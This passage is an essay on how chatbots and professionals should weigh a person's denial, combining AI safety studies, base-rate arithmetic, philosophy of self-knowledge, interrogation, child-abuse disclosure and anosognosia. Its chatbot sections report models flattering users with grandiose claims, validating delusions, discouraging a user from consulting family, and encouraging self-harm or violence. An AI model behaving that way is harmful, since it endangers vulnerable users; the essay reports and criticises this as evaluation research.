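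*Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, an informal report by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, traces date disbelief mainly to supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In this stage of training, a model learns to imitate example answers, often ones written by another model. The team measured the disbelief by giving the model 800 prompts that asked for summaries of documents from 2026 and counting how often it doubted that the year was 2026.

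The researchers then took Gemini 3 Flash as it was before fine-tuning and trained it several times on the same 10,000 prompts, changing only the source of the answers. The prompts came from the training data of an unrelated model, Olmo 3. The disbelief persisted when the answers came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not when they came from Olmo's training data or from two other models, so it must have come largely from Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers.

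For 734 of the prompts, either Gemini's or Olmo's answer mentioned a date. Dropping those prompts from the training data had almost no effect on the disbelief. Keeping them but replacing Gemini's answers to them with Olmo's eliminated it, even though the other 9,266 answers still came from Gemini. The team thinks the model learns the habit most strongly from examples about dates, but that the habit fits so well with the rest of Gemini's answers that it returns when those examples are missing. The team doesn't know which of the remaining examples bring it back.

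This experiment concerned dates rather than users' minds, and nobody argued back. But if distrust of users spreads through training in a similar way, a model could keep calling denials symptoms even after a company deleted every training example of this. Adding examples of a model taking a denial seriously would probably work better.

### Chatbots that go along with delusions

Some chatbots fail by never concluding that anything is wrong. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines the chat logs of 19 people who, by their own account or their family's, had suffered psychological harm from chatbots. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. The researchers defined 28 kinds of message, from declarations of love to encouragement of violence, and used a language model to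 label the logs. On a sample of 560 messages, its labels matched those of the human majority 77.9 percent of the time.

The users showed delusional thinking in 15.5 percent of their messages, and 37.5 percent of the chatbots' messages ascribed grand significance to the user or the conversation. In one typical reply, a chatbot told a user that the idea he had just described was the kind that turns into intellectual property worth billions.

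Two of the researchers read every message that the model had labelled as suicidal and confirmed 69. After these messages, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or mentioned outside help in 56.4 percent of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9 percent. One of the 19 users died by suicide while messaging a chatbot. The researchers also confirmed 82 messages about harming other people. They report the share of replies that encouraged or facilitated violence as 17 percent in their text but 33.3 percent in their chart. One user wanted to kill staff at an AI company because he believed it had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he first try to resurrect her and then, if he still wanted revenge, take it with her beside him.

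Moore and colleagues recruited people who reported harm and left out logs without signs of delusion, so these percentages don't apply to ordinary conversations. The logs also can't show whether a chatbot caused a delusion or only reinforced it, but they do show that people in danger received these replies. The man with the roundabouts would lose some dignity and perhaps an evening to a false alarm, while a missed warning did far greater harm to some of these 19 people.

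In one of the 28 kinds of message, the chatbot dismisses evidence against the story that it and the user share. A flattering judgment, such as "you have made a historic discovery", can therefore be as closed to correction as an insulting one, such as "you are manic", though the user seldom wants to correct the flattering one.

*"AI Psychosis" in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on how chatbots respond to a delusional user. One of the researchers spent 116 turns talking to an early GPT-5 model while playing Lee, a withdrawn and depressed man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation. The team then tested five other models, giving them none of this conversation, the first 50 turns or all 116, as though it were their own. Each model then received a test message, such as a plan to stop taking psychiatric medication or to cut off family.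 Human raters scored 195 of the 200 responses from 0 to 3 on four risky behaviours, such as accepting the delusion as true, and four protective ones, such as questioning it or suggesting outside help.

| Model | Average risk | Average safety |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 1.51 | 0.37 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 |

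A longer history made GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro worse. GPT-4o's risk score rose from 0.77 with no history to 2.12 with the full history. In one full-history test, Lee wondered whether he was unwell, and GPT-4o assured him that the glitches were real and that "we are on the right track". GPT-4o kept its judgment that he was well, though we can't tell from a single reply whether anything would have changed it. In another test, Gemini 3 Pro declined to help Lee explain the simulation to his family. It told him that they would see a breakdown and might try to have him medicated or locked up, which explained away their concern before they had expressed any.

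GPT-5.2 Instant and Claude Opus 4.5 became more protective as the conversation history grew. GPT-5.2 Instant's safety score rose from 1.71 with no history to 2.71 after 50 turns. The model sometimes quoted Lee's earlier words as the reason for its concern, such as his remark that the chatbot was the only part of reality he was still certain of. A user who sees the evidence for a judgment can dispute the quotation or explain what he meant.

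The model that OpenAI criticised for reading too much into users' emotions was thus one of the two safest with a deluded user. The experiment can't establish whether the same wariness produced both results, because every history in it belonged to someone who was becoming ill, so expressing concern and suggesting help always counted as safe. A chatbot that told everybody to see a doctor would have scored well. There is some evidence that GPT-5.2 Instant wasn't doing that. When it had no history, it often read Lee's claims charitably, and treated his talk of having administrator access to reality as a metaphor. Nicholls and colleagues count this as a weakness, since it could delay help for someone who meant it literally, but it would have been the right reading for a user who was speaking in metaphors.

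### Simulated users who play down their symptoms

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026, *Nature Medicine*) describes SIM-VAIL, an audit that includes well users for comparison. A language model played users with one of five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder or insecure attachment) and one of six aims, such as getting the chatbot to agree with a harmful belief. The researchers ran each of the 30 combinations three times against each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations of at most ten turns. Another model scored the chatbots' behaviour from 1 (not concerning) to 10 (clearly harmful).

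Scores were worst for psychosis and mania, and they worsened as conversations went on. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best average, 1.02 (lower is better), followed by GPT-5 at 3.02, while Grok 4 did worst. A Claude model had both played the users and scored the replies, so the researchers retested Claude Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5 in those roles. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score worsened to 1.9, which was still the best. Twenty-seven clinicians also rated a sample of exchanges. Their ratings correlated only moderately with the automatic scores (0.49), but correlated even less with one another (0.41). The newest of the nine chatbots dates from September 2025, and their makers have since released newer models.

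One of the six aims, playing down symptoms, comes close to a denial. In the supplement to *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, the simulated manic user with this aim has friends or clinicians who worry that he may be manic. He attributes his behaviour to passion or ambition and invites the chatbot to agree that they are overreacting. Playing down symptoms was particularly effective at drawing concerning replies when the simulated user had depression, mania or psychosis. Chatbots can thus accept a denial too readily. In the manic case they did so even though the user had given them independent evidence by reporting other people's worries.

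The healthy counterpart plays down something ordinary, such as a week of poor sleep, and the chatbot is supposed to give sensible advice without treating him as ill. Replies to healthy users were less concerning overall. This is reassuring about chatbots' tendency to encourage harm, but it is little evidence about false accusations, because the main score mostly measures dangerous behaviour, and a healthy user gives a chatbot fewer opportunities for it. The scoring scheme has a separate item for stigma, with "pathologizing normal emotions" among its examples, but the same item also covers blame, stereotyping and dismissing distress. Even a high score on it therefore wouldn't show that a chatbot had mistaken a well person for an ill one.

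None of these three studies measures how a chatbot's judgment of a user changes after the user denies it. A suitable experiment would stop a conversation just after the chatbot has told the user that he seems manic, then continue it in three versions, in which he denies it, agrees, or denies it and describes his sleep. After each, the researchers would ask the model how likely mania is and check whether its advice has changed, since a model's stated confidence may not match its behavior. Half the simulated users would be well. If the model's confidence that the user was manic rose in every version, the judgment would be self-sealing in the strongest sense. Nicholls and colleagues' method of giving several models the same prepared history would suit this experiment.

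### Why most alarms would be false

The downside of training chatbots to catch more of the people in danger depends on how rare the danger is. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users and 0.01 percent of messages show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania.

Suppose a detector checks each user once a week. The figures for its accuracy are assumed here, since OpenAI gives none in that announcement. It catches 90 percent of the users who show such signs (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 99 percent of those who don't (its specificity). Most people would call that a good detector. Out of a million users, 700 show the signs and the detector flags 630 of them. The other 999,300 don't, but it wrongly flags 1 percent of them, which is 9,993 people. So it flags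 10,623 people in all and is right about 630:

630 / (630 + 9,993) ≈ 5.9 percent

It wrongly flags about sixteen people for every one it flags correctly. Because very few people show signs, its specificity matters far more than its sensitivity.

| Assumed specificity | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 630 | 9,993 | 5.9% |
| 99.9% | 630 | 999 | 38.7% |
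| 99.99% | 630 | 100 | 86.3% |

OpenAI makes the same point in a footnote. It writes that "we have to tolerate some false positives" to find a useful share of the unsafe conversations. It compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

The 0.07 percent figure is uncertain. OpenAI warns that small differences in how it measures such rare events can change the figure considerably. The figure also counts people who show "possible signs" of illness, so it will include some who are well and miss some who are ill.

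Moore and colleagues used a language model to label messages in the chat logs of 19 users, all of whom had shown signs of delusion. The model labelled 133 messages as expressing violent thoughts, and the researchers confirmed 82 of them, or 61.7 percent. For suicidal thoughts, they confirmed 69 out of 81. Among the general public, where such messages are much rarer, a smaller share of the messages it flagged would be correctly labelled.

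Checking the same person repeatedly makes a false alarm more likely. If a system with a 1 percent error rate checks a user who is well twenty times, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 18 percent. In practice the errors wouldn't be independent, because the same capital letters would mislead the system each time or not at all, so the true figure would be between 1 and 18 percent.

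None of this is an argument for switching detectors off. Nicholls and colleagues cite a figure of over 900 million ChatGPT users. If that many people used it in one week, 0.07 percent of them would be 630,000 people. The assumed detector would find 567,000 of them, miss 63,000, and wrongly flag about nine million other users. Whether that is acceptable depends on how the chatbot treats the people it wrongly flags. A slightly gentler reply or a question about sleep does a well person almost no harm, but telling him that he is manic and then refusing to believe him when he says he isn't does a good deal more.

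A chatbot may also have evidence besides a flag. If someone mentions that he hasn't slept for four nights and has just emptied his savings account, the chance that he is ill may be far above 6 percent. But the chatbot can't count the same evidence twice. If the detector flagged the man with the roundabouts because of his capital letters and exclamation marks, the rise from 0.07 percent to 5.9 percent already accounts for them.

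His denial changes the figure very little. The figure falls from 5.9 percent to about 5.0 percent with the denial rates from the first table of invented users, where people with the condition deny it slightly less often than others. It rises to about 7.0 percent if the rates are swapped, so that a denial is a symptom. Even on the assumption most favourable to the chatbot's remark that people in a manic episode typically deny it, there would still be a 93 percent chance that he shows no signs of mania or psychosis beyond a strong interest in roundabouts.

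## How much weight a person's denial deserves

The man with the roundabouts denies being manic, but with the invented denial rates used so far, his denial barely changes the probability that he is. Real denial rates depend on how well people can tell whether the thing they are denying is true of them, and on how many of the people it is true of have a reason to hide it. Philosophers have mostly studied how well people know their own minds. Counsellors, detectives and child protection workers have had to decide, often with little other evidence, whether someone who says "no" is hiding something.

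### Where first-person authority comes from

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* lists four ways in which people's knowledge of their own minds may be special. It may be unusually secure, they may reach it by a method nobody else can use, they may stand in a special relation to their attitudes because they form them themselves, and what they say about their own minds may carry a presumption of truth. That presumption is called first-person authority, and philosophers disagree about its source.

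According to the traditional account of privileged access, associated with Descartes, each person is directly aware of their own thoughts, while everyone else has to infer them from what the person says and does. In the strongest version, nobody can be wrong about their own present thoughts, so contradicting a sincere report is always a mistake. In weaker versions, the person is only better placed than anyone else to know, so an observer with very good evidence could correctly contradict them.

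Donald Davidson, in his essay *First Person Authority* (1984), looked for the source of a speaker's authority about his own mind in how people understand one another. A listener has to work out both what a speaker's words mean and what the speaker believes from the same evidence. The speaker doesn't have to interpret himself this way, and the listener has nothing to interpret unless he assumes that the speaker generally knows what he means. Davidson accepted that a speaker can sometimes be wrong about his own attitudes, so a listener can reject some self-reports but not all of them. A chatbot that disbelieved everything the man said about himself would have no grounds for interpreting any of his messages, including the ones it took as signs of mania.

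Moran (2001) argues in *Authority and Estrangement* that people have authority over their attitudes because they settle them by making up their minds. A woman asked whether she believes it will rain looks at the sky rather than examining herself, and by deciding whether it will rain she settles what she believes. Moran also describes a patient whose analyst has convinced her, with good evidence, that she feels betrayed by someone. When she considers whether that person did betray her, she can't say that he did, so she knows about her feeling only as an outsider might. On this view, someone who contradicts a self-report may have the facts right, but the person who gave the report still has to make up her own mind. The account works best for beliefs and intentions, and less well for conditions such as mania, because people can't settle whether they are manic by deciding the matter.

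Dorit Bar-On's *Speaking My Mind* (2004) compares statements such as "I'm so bored" to yawns. The words express the boredom directly, although unlike a yawn they can be true or false. It would be odd to ask the speaker how she knows she is bored. Anyone who contradicts her must suppose that she is insincere or that something has gone wrong in the expression, as when a dental patient cries out in pain before the drill has touched the tooth. This account fits present feelings very well but is less helpful with denials such as "I'm not manic", because nothing like a yawn expresses not being manic, and the man who says it is drawing a conclusion about himself using a medical term.

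Only the strongest version of privileged access would make a person's denial final. The other accounts allow that the person might be wrong about their own mental state, but they all require a specific reason to think so, and the person's disagreement is not such a reason.

### How people misjudge themselves

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, collected evidence that people are often wrong about why they do things. In their best-known experiment, presented as a consumer survey in a shop, they asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality, and why. The pairs were identical, but people chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, possibly because shoppers tend to look at everything before choosing. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked directly whether it might have mattered,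 virtually everyone denied it.

These denials were sincere as far as anyone can tell, but position must have influenced many of the people who made them. The denials were useless as evidence because people denied that position had influenced them whether or not it had, which makes the likelihood ratio of a denial about 1.

People were no more reliable when they said that something had affected them than when they denied it. In another experiment, 152 students read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, some of them in a version without a description of a baby's filthy crib. Leaving out the description made no detectable difference to the emotional effect they reported, but 86 percent of those who had read it said it had increased the effect.

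This research doesn't show that an observer should overrule people about their own motives. Nisbett and Wilson chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, and they admit that their own predictions about what would influence people were no more accurate than the people's reports. They discovered the effect of position by accident, while trying to find out whether the smell of the clothes mattered. A chatbot may likewise be no better able than a user to explain why he wrote forty messages about roundabouts.

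In "Telling More Than We Can Know" (1977), Nisbett and Wilson concede that some participants may have denied an influence to avoid looking silly, and that another cause may have mattered more than the one being tested. They limit their conclusion to the causes of judgments and behaviour. They think people know their current sensations and what they are paying attention to, and know more than observers do about their own emotions, evaluations and plans.

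In *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2008) argues that people make gross errors about their own current experience, even when they reflect on it carefully. In one of his examples, his wife remarks that he seems angry about having to do the dishes again. He denies it, searches himself in good faith and finds no anger, but decides that he is wrong because she reads his face better than he reads his feelings.

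His wife could see his face, so she had evidence besides his denial. A chatbot that receives only text has much less to go on. His wife could also be wrong, but her inference can be tested. If he was humming over the sink two minutes later, that would count against her inference.

Most of Schwitzgebel's other examples concern the details of experience, such as how much of the visual field is clear at once, or whether thinking feels like anything beyond images and inner speech. Somebody can answer these questions badly and still know that he is sad. In *The empirical case against introspection*, Peels (2016) examined five experimental arguments against introspection and replied that the experiments either don't test introspection or don't show that it is unreliable. The case against people knowing their own motives is much stronger than the case against them knowing their present feelings.

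### What the denial is about

How much a denial is worth thus depends on what the person is denying.

| What the person denies | Example | What the denial is worth |
|---|---|---|
| A present feeling or intention | "I'm not upset" | A good deal, if it is sincere |
| A cause of their own behaviour | "I'm not writing this because I'm lonely" | Little, though the listener's guess may be no better |
| A character trait | "I'm not an impatient person" | Something, but friends have watched the same behaviour for years |
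| A clinical condition | "I'm not manic" | Little as a diagnosis, more for the facts behind it |

Sincerity is separate from authority. A fraudster can lie about what he intends because he knows what it is. A listener who doubts a stated intention usually suspects a lie, but can doubt a stated motive while thinking the speaker is honestly mistaken. Evidence of dishonesty, such as a story that has changed since yesterday, is therefore a reason to doubt a stated intention, but is little help in judging whether someone understands his own motives.

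With a clinical condition, the verdict and the facts come apart. The man can't tell by introspection whether a doctor would diagnose mania. But he knows how he feels, what he plans to do about the roundabouts, and roughly how long he slept. So the chatbot has reason to give his bare "no" little weight and the eight hours of sleep considerably more. (Some illnesses may damage the ability to notice that one is ill, which makes denials of them a harder case.)

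### Drinkers who deny a problem

Addiction counsellors once widely regarded denial as a typical feature of alcoholism, and many tried to break it down by confronting the drinker. Miller, Benefield and Tonigan (1993), in *Enhancing motivation for change in problem drinking*, compared this approach with a gentler one. They randomly assigned 42 problem drinkers to three groups. Two groups had a two-session checkup designed to motivate them to change, one with a directive, confrontational counsellor and the other with a client-centred counsellor, who listens and doesn't argue. The third group had the checkup later.

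The confrontational style produced significantly more resistance from clients. Resistance includes arguing and interrupting as well as denial, and counsellors had been reading it as a sign of a drinking problem. Because clients were assigned to counsellors at random, the difference came from the counselling. A counsellor who judged the severity of a client's drinking by their resistance would therefore have been relying partly on a reaction to his own manner.

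Everyone in the study had a drinking problem, so it can't show whether denial distinguishes people who have one from people who don't. To find out, the researchers would have had to confront some moderate drinkers too and see how many denied having a problem, as most probably would.

The study's results on drinking are more mixed than its reputation suggests. Across the groups, people cut their drinking by 57 percent within six weeks and were still drinking less a year later, but the two counselling styles didn't differ in overall effect. The more a counsellor confronted a client, the more that client was drinking at one year (r = 0.65). That is a strong correlation for a study of people, but the amount of confrontation within each style wasn't randomly assigned, so the counsellors may have confronted the heaviest drinkers most.

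Miller had already begun to develop motivational interviewing, a method in which the counsellor draws out the client's own reasons for changing. *Toward a Theory of Motivational Interviewing* traces the method to an unexpected finding in an earlier trial, for which Miller had trained nine counsellors. How a counsellor dealt with clients affected how well the clients did. The Society of Clinical Psychology's *Motivational Interviewing, Motivational Enhancement Therapy (MET), and MET plus CBT* now rates the evidence for the method with substance use as strong, and recommends it particularly for clients who are reluctant or defensive. When a client says he has no problem, counsellors using the method keep talking with him about his drinking without first making him admit to anything.

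### Suspects who say they didn't do it

The psychologist Saul Kassin has often asked detectives whether they worry that innocent people might confess under their questioning. The most common answer, he writes, is "No, because I do not interrogate innocent people."

The detectives mean that they have already judged which suspects are lying before they interrogate them. In the Reid technique, the most influential American method, an investigator first interviews a person to judge whether he is lying. If the investigator thinks he is, an interrogation follows that aims at a confession. *Police-Induced Confessions, 2.0* (Kassin, Cleary and colleagues, 2025) describes how the investigator begins the interrogation by flatly asserting that the suspect is guilty, then rejects his denials and may present evidence that doesn't exist. Later the investigator offers the suspect two explanations for the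 crime, both of which assume that he did it.

Everything then depends on how well the interviewer detects lies in the first interview. Untrained people correctly distinguish lies from truth 54 percent of the time on average, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and Kassin and colleagues report that training and experience do not significantly improve accuracy. If an interviewer is right 54 percent of the time about both liars and truthful people, a verdict of "lying" has a likelihood ratio of 54 divided by 46, or about 1.17. That verdict would raise the interviewer's confidence in a suspect's guilt from 50 percent to 54 percent, which is a poor reason to refuse to hear any further denial.

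Meissner and Kassin (2002), in *He's Guilty!*, tested whether police are better at telling true denials from false ones. They showed videotapes to 44 investigators from Florida and Ontario, 20 students trained in interrogation and 20 untrained students. Each tape showed eight suspects, four guilty and four innocent, who all repeatedly denied the crime. The investigators were more confident than the students but no more accurate. Meissner and Kassin also found that training and experience made people more likely to call a suspect deceptive but no better at telling who was.

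All the suspects in this experiment denied the crime, so a denial alone could not help viewers tell who was guilty. Viewers could judge only by how the suspects denied it, and those with police experience were more suspicious but no more accurate. Outside the laboratory some guilty people confess, so a denial should count slightly in a suspect's favour.

In *Behavioral Confirmation in the Interrogation Room*, Kassin, Goldstein and Savitsky (2003) studied how interrogators who presume guilt respond to denials. They paired 104 psychology students as interrogators and suspects. Half the suspects were guilty of a mock theft, and half the interrogators were led to expect that most suspects were guilty, giving 13 pairs for each combination. The interrogators who expected guilt chose more questions that presumed it, used more interrogation techniques and pressed harder for a confession, particularly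 when the suspect was innocent. Another 78 students, who listened to recordings, thought the suspects questioned by interrogators expecting guilt sounded more defensive and somewhat more guilty.

An innocent person's denials seem to have made the questioning tougher. If guilty and innocent suspects both sound defensive under pressure, a listener who treats defensiveness as a sign of guilt cannot tell them apart.

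These were students in a staged theft, with little to lose. Welner and DeLisi (2025), in *False Confessions*, an article that the Reid firm hosts on its website, object that research in this field relies too heavily on such exercises, which can't reproduce the pressures of a serious investigation. This is fair, and a murderer may well reveal his guilt in ways that a student playing a thief doesn't. But Kassin and colleagues cite later experiments that support the 2003 result, one of them with police officers as interviewers. Even if the objection holds, the detectives' answer to Kassin still needs evidence that their first interviews clear innocent people.

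### Children who say nothing happened

In suspected child abuse, believing a false denial can leave a child with the abuser. The psychiatrist Roland Summit wrote *The Child Sexual Abuse Accommodation Syndrome* (1983) because adults so often disbelieved children who did tell. The paper describes five features of abused children's behaviour: secrecy, helplessness, entrapment and accommodation, delayed and unconvincing disclosure, and retraction. A child may keep quiet because the abuser has told her that nobody will believe her, that the family will break up, or that he will kill her dog. If she does tell, she may later take it back.

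This was a humane and often correct explanation of why a truthful child might tell her story late and inconsistently. Summit warned against applying it rigidly and wrote that nobody should discount a child who seeks help at once. But some professionals began to use it in reverse, to work out whether abuse had happened. London, Bruck and colleagues (2005), in *Disclosure of Child Sexual Abuse*, quote an expert witness in an American trial who said he would find it suspicious if a child described everything in the first interview. In an English libel case, another expert said the two most common reports she heard from abused children of preschool age were fragments and "flat denials".

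The witness who distrusted a full account was being consistent. By the averaging rule, anyone who counts denial as evidence of abuse must also count ready disclosure as evidence against it. In practice, that means doubting the children who speak most clearly. The alternative is to treat denial, disclosure and retraction all as signs of abuse, but then nothing the child says can count as evidence against abuse.

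A New Jersey court convicted Margaret Kelly Michaels, a day nursery worker, of 115 counts of sexual abuse involving 20 children, after an expert testified that the children's behaviour was consistent with child sexual abuse accommodation syndrome. Michaels spent five years in prison before an appeals court overturned her conviction, partly because the trial court shouldn't have admitted the syndrome as a tool for diagnosing abuse.

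Summit himself objected to this use in 1992, calling the syndrome "a clinical opinion, not a scientific instrument". Few people seem to have noticed his correction. *Review of the contemporary literature on how children report sexual abuse* (2008) found 139 articles in a psychology database that cited his original paper and nine that cited the correction.

The 1983 paper contained no data on how often abused children deny abuse. London and colleagues looked for such data and found that only about a third of adults who reported childhood abuse said they had told anyone at the time. This supports what Summit wrote about secrecy, but it doesn't show that the others denied the abuse, since most of those adults may never have been asked. In studies of children whom professionals did question, an average of 36 percent didn't disclose abuse, with a range of 4 to 76 percent across studies. London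 and colleagues warn against relying on that average, because some of the children had probably not been abused and were telling the truth.

Several studies looked separately at cases where abuse seemed well established. In one study of 399 children, 15 percent of those with established or highly probable abuse didn't disclose it, compared with 43 percent of all the children examined. The rate among the remaining children must have been above 43 percent, because the overall rate is an average of the two groups. The likelihood ratio of non-disclosure was therefore below 15 divided by 43, or about 0.35. On these figures, a child's "no" would lower a suspicion of 50 percent to 26 percent or less.

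The calculation is partly circular. Investigators often classify a case as established because the child has said so, which keeps children who deny abuse out of that group. Thomas Lyon, a legal scholar and psychologist, argues in *False Denials* (2007) that this bias makes false denials look rarer than they are. Children who have already told someone are also more likely to reach an investigator. In one study that London and colleagues review, 86 percent of the children who had disclosed before the formal interview disclosed during it, compared with 14 percent of those who had not.

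To avoid the circularity, researchers need cases where the evidence of abuse doesn't depend on what the child says. Lyon looked at children with gonorrhoea, which is very strong evidence of sexual contact, and found that many of them denied abuse. London, Bruck and colleagues (2008) replied that these children might not be typical of abused children, and concluded that denial is uncommon in valid cases that reach a forensic evaluation. A bibliography from the US National Children's Advocacy Center (NCAC, 2025) summarises a 2024 survey in which 199 researchers and 267 child protection workers still disagreed about how often abused children deny or retract.

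### The most a denial can prove

Always accepting a denial would do a lot of harm, especially if the people who most need help are the most likely to refuse it. Frightened children deny abuse, drinkers deny drinking, and guilty suspects deny their crimes. *Childhood Sexual Abuse* compared what children had told a forensic unit with what the same people said twenty years later, and found that those who disclosed only later had more symptoms of trauma as adults. Chatbots have also mistakenly accepted denials, reassuring simulated manic users who played down their symptoms.

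These are reasons to give a denial little weight as evidence of innocence or health, but treating it as evidence of guilt or illness is almost never justified. The likelihood ratio is the share of affected people who deny divided by the share of unaffected people who deny. The first share can't exceed 100 percent, and the second is usually close to 100 percent because most people deny a false accusation. The ratio can therefore hardly rise above 1, though it can fall far below 1.

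Suppose that 97 percent of unaffected people deny something when asked, and that the listener starts out 50 percent confident that it is true.

| Share of affected people who deny | Likelihood ratio of a denial | Confidence after a denial |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.15 | 13% |
| 50% | 0.52 | 34% |
| 90% | 0.93 | 48% |
| 100% | 1.03 | 51% |

Even if every affected person denied it, a denial would add only one percentage point. Lyon disagrees with London and colleagues about which of the upper rows is closest to the truth for abused children. The answer matters a great deal for whether an investigator should keep asking questions, but a child's denial isn't a sign of abuse in any of those rows. A denial could be a strong sign of abuse only if children who hadn't been abused often said that they had. Professionals who believe that children rarely make false accusations therefore have the least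 reason to count a denial as evidence of abuse.

A denial that carries little weight doesn't cancel other evidence either. If a doctor is 95 percent sure that a child with gonorrhoea has been abused, and half of all abused children deny it, the child's denial lowers that to about 90 percent. The doctor should still act. A counsellor with a client's blood tests or a detective with a fingerprint is in much the same position. They don't have to persuade the person to agree, and they gain nothing by counting the denial as further proof.

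A denial can be strong evidence of the thing denied when unaffected people would hardly ever make it. For example, if a guest announces, before anyone has felt ill, that he didn't put anything in the soup, he has said something that innocent guests almost never say. But in the case of the man with the roundabouts, the chatbot brought up mania, and nearly anyone would have answered as he did.

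## Anosognosia and the dispute over insight

Doctors are sometimes right to disregard a denial almost completely. A stroke in one half of the brain can paralyse the opposite side of the body, and some patients with this paralysis insist that they can move both arms. The neurologist Joseph Babinski described two such patients to the French Neurological Society in June 1914. He called the condition anosognosia, from the Greek for lacking knowledge of a disease. Psychiatrists later applied the word to people with schizophrenia who say they aren't ill. This use is far more contentious, because psychiatrists can't observe anything as obvious as a paralysed arm.

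### Patients who say they can move

One of Babinski's patients never mentioned that her left side was almost completely paralysed. When he asked her to move her left arm, she stayed still and silent, as if he were talking to somebody else. In *Anosognosia and denial after right hemisphere stroke*, Azouvi and Peskine write that some patients, when asked why a paralysed arm didn't move, say they are too tired or not interested. Some admit the paralysis while the examiner is demonstrating it, then deny it again a few minutes later.

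A patient with anosognosia who says "I'm too tired" protects a belief the same way a chatbot does when it concludes that a user "must be lying about his sleep." But in anosognosia the patient is the one who can't be corrected, and the examiner has the evidence.

The condition is more common after damage to the right half of the brain. Among 566 stroke patients in Copenhagen, 36 percent of those with right-sided damage had it, compared with 9 percent of those with left-sided damage. It usually fades. Of 58 patients with right-sided strokes, 32 percent had it after three days, 18 percent after a week and 5 percent after six months.

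Doctors can also produce anosognosia for a few minutes. In the Wada procedure, they inject a barbiturate into the artery that supplies one half of the brain, which briefly weakens the opposite side of the body. Azouvi and Peskine cite a study in which 30 of 31 people denied the weakness after an injection on the right, and 15 of 31 after one on the left. Because the doctors had caused the weakness, they knew about it without relying on what the patients said.

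### What the examiner can see

The most widely used test for anosognosia is a short interview that Edoardo Bisiach and colleagues published in 1986. *The Assessment of the Motor and Non-Motor Aspects of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia* (Beccherle, Bertagnoli and Moro, 2025) explains how an examiner scores it.

| Score | When the patient acknowledges the paralysis |
|---|---|
| 0 | In answer to a general question about their health |
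| 1 | When asked about the strength of their limbs |
| 2 | Only after the examiner has demonstrated it |
| 3 | Never |

The score measures awareness of the paralysis, which the examiner establishes separately. *Anosognosia for hemiplegia as a tripartite disconnection syndrome* (Pacella, Foulon and colleagues, 2019) compared 95 patients who scored 2 or 3 with 79 who scored 0. All 174 had severe weakness in the left arm on a standard scale of muscle strength. The patients' statements about their arms determined which group they were in, but did not affect whether the researchers considered them paralysed.

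Even in anosognosia, a patient's denial is evidence against paralysis. If 32 percent of paralysed patients deny being paralysed, and nearly everyone who can move does too, a denial has a likelihood ratio of about 0.32. It would lower the probability of paralysis from 50 percent to 24 percent. But suppose the patient's arm also drops when the examiner lets go of it, and this is a thousand times as likely if the patient is paralysed. Together, the drop and the denial would raise the probability from 50 percent to 99.7 percent. The examiner can disregard the denial because the arm's drop is such strong evidence.

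The interview can still mislead. Beccherle and colleagues point out that a patient who knows about the paralysis may not mention it because something else, such as pain, bothers him more. In one sample of 128 patients, the share classified as having anosognosia fell from 23 percent to 10 percent when researchers stopped counting people who acknowledged the paralysis as soon as someone asked about it. Patients interviewed repeatedly may also learn which answers the examiner expects.

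### Why they don't know, and the cold water

According to one account, the fault is in how the brain monitors movement. When a person decides to lift an arm, the brain predicts what the movement will feel like and compares the prediction with the signals that come back. If a stroke disrupts this comparison, the patient may take the intended movement for a real one. In a variant, the patient no longer forms the intention to move, so no mismatch arises.

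Another account holds that the patient is protecting himself from terrible news. Gainotti (2026), in *Theoretical, Clinical, and Rehabilitative Aspects of Anosognosia an Extended Editorial*, traces this idea to Babinski, who noticed that some of his patients had feared paralysis for years before they had it. In the 1950s Weinstein and Kahn asked relatives what stroke patients had been like before their strokes. According to *Case report of anosognosia for hemiplegia*, they found that the patients with anosognosia had more often coped with trouble by denying it. This finding is suggestive, but relatives who have just watched someone deny a paralysis may remember earlier denials more readily. The Wada results also fit this account poorly, because weakness that lasts a few minutes gives the patient little to protect himself from.

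Pacella and colleagues found that no single injury explained anosognosia. The best statistical model combined damage to several brain structures with damage to the connections in three systems. They link these systems to monitoring movement, to beliefs about oneself, and to noticing what matters. They conclude that the patient must fail both to detect that the arm didn't move and to revise the old belief that it moves. *Updating beliefs beyond the here-and-now* describes a test of the second failure in 26 patients, using a model of how people weigh existing beliefs against sensory evidence.

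Cold water in the ear can briefly restore a patient's knowledge that they are paralysed. It stimulates the balance organs and shifts the patient's sense of where things are. V. S. Ramachandran tried it on a patient called BM, who then remembered being paralysed (*Anosognosia in parietal lobe syndrome*, 1995). *The Brain That Misplaced Its Body* (Shreeve, 1995) describes Mrs. M., a 76-year-old Californian in a wheelchair who answered questions coherently but insisted that nothing was wrong with her left side. After the cold water, she could perceive the paralysis for a while.

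If BM remembered the paralysis, some part of her brain must have recorded it. But Ramachandran's patients did not act as if they secretly knew. Given a choice between a one-handed and a two-handed task, they chose the two-handed task on 17 of 18 trials, and kept choosing it after they had failed. Other patients who deny being paralysed never try to get out of their chairs alone, which suggests that they know in some sense. Anosognosia may well be more than one condition.

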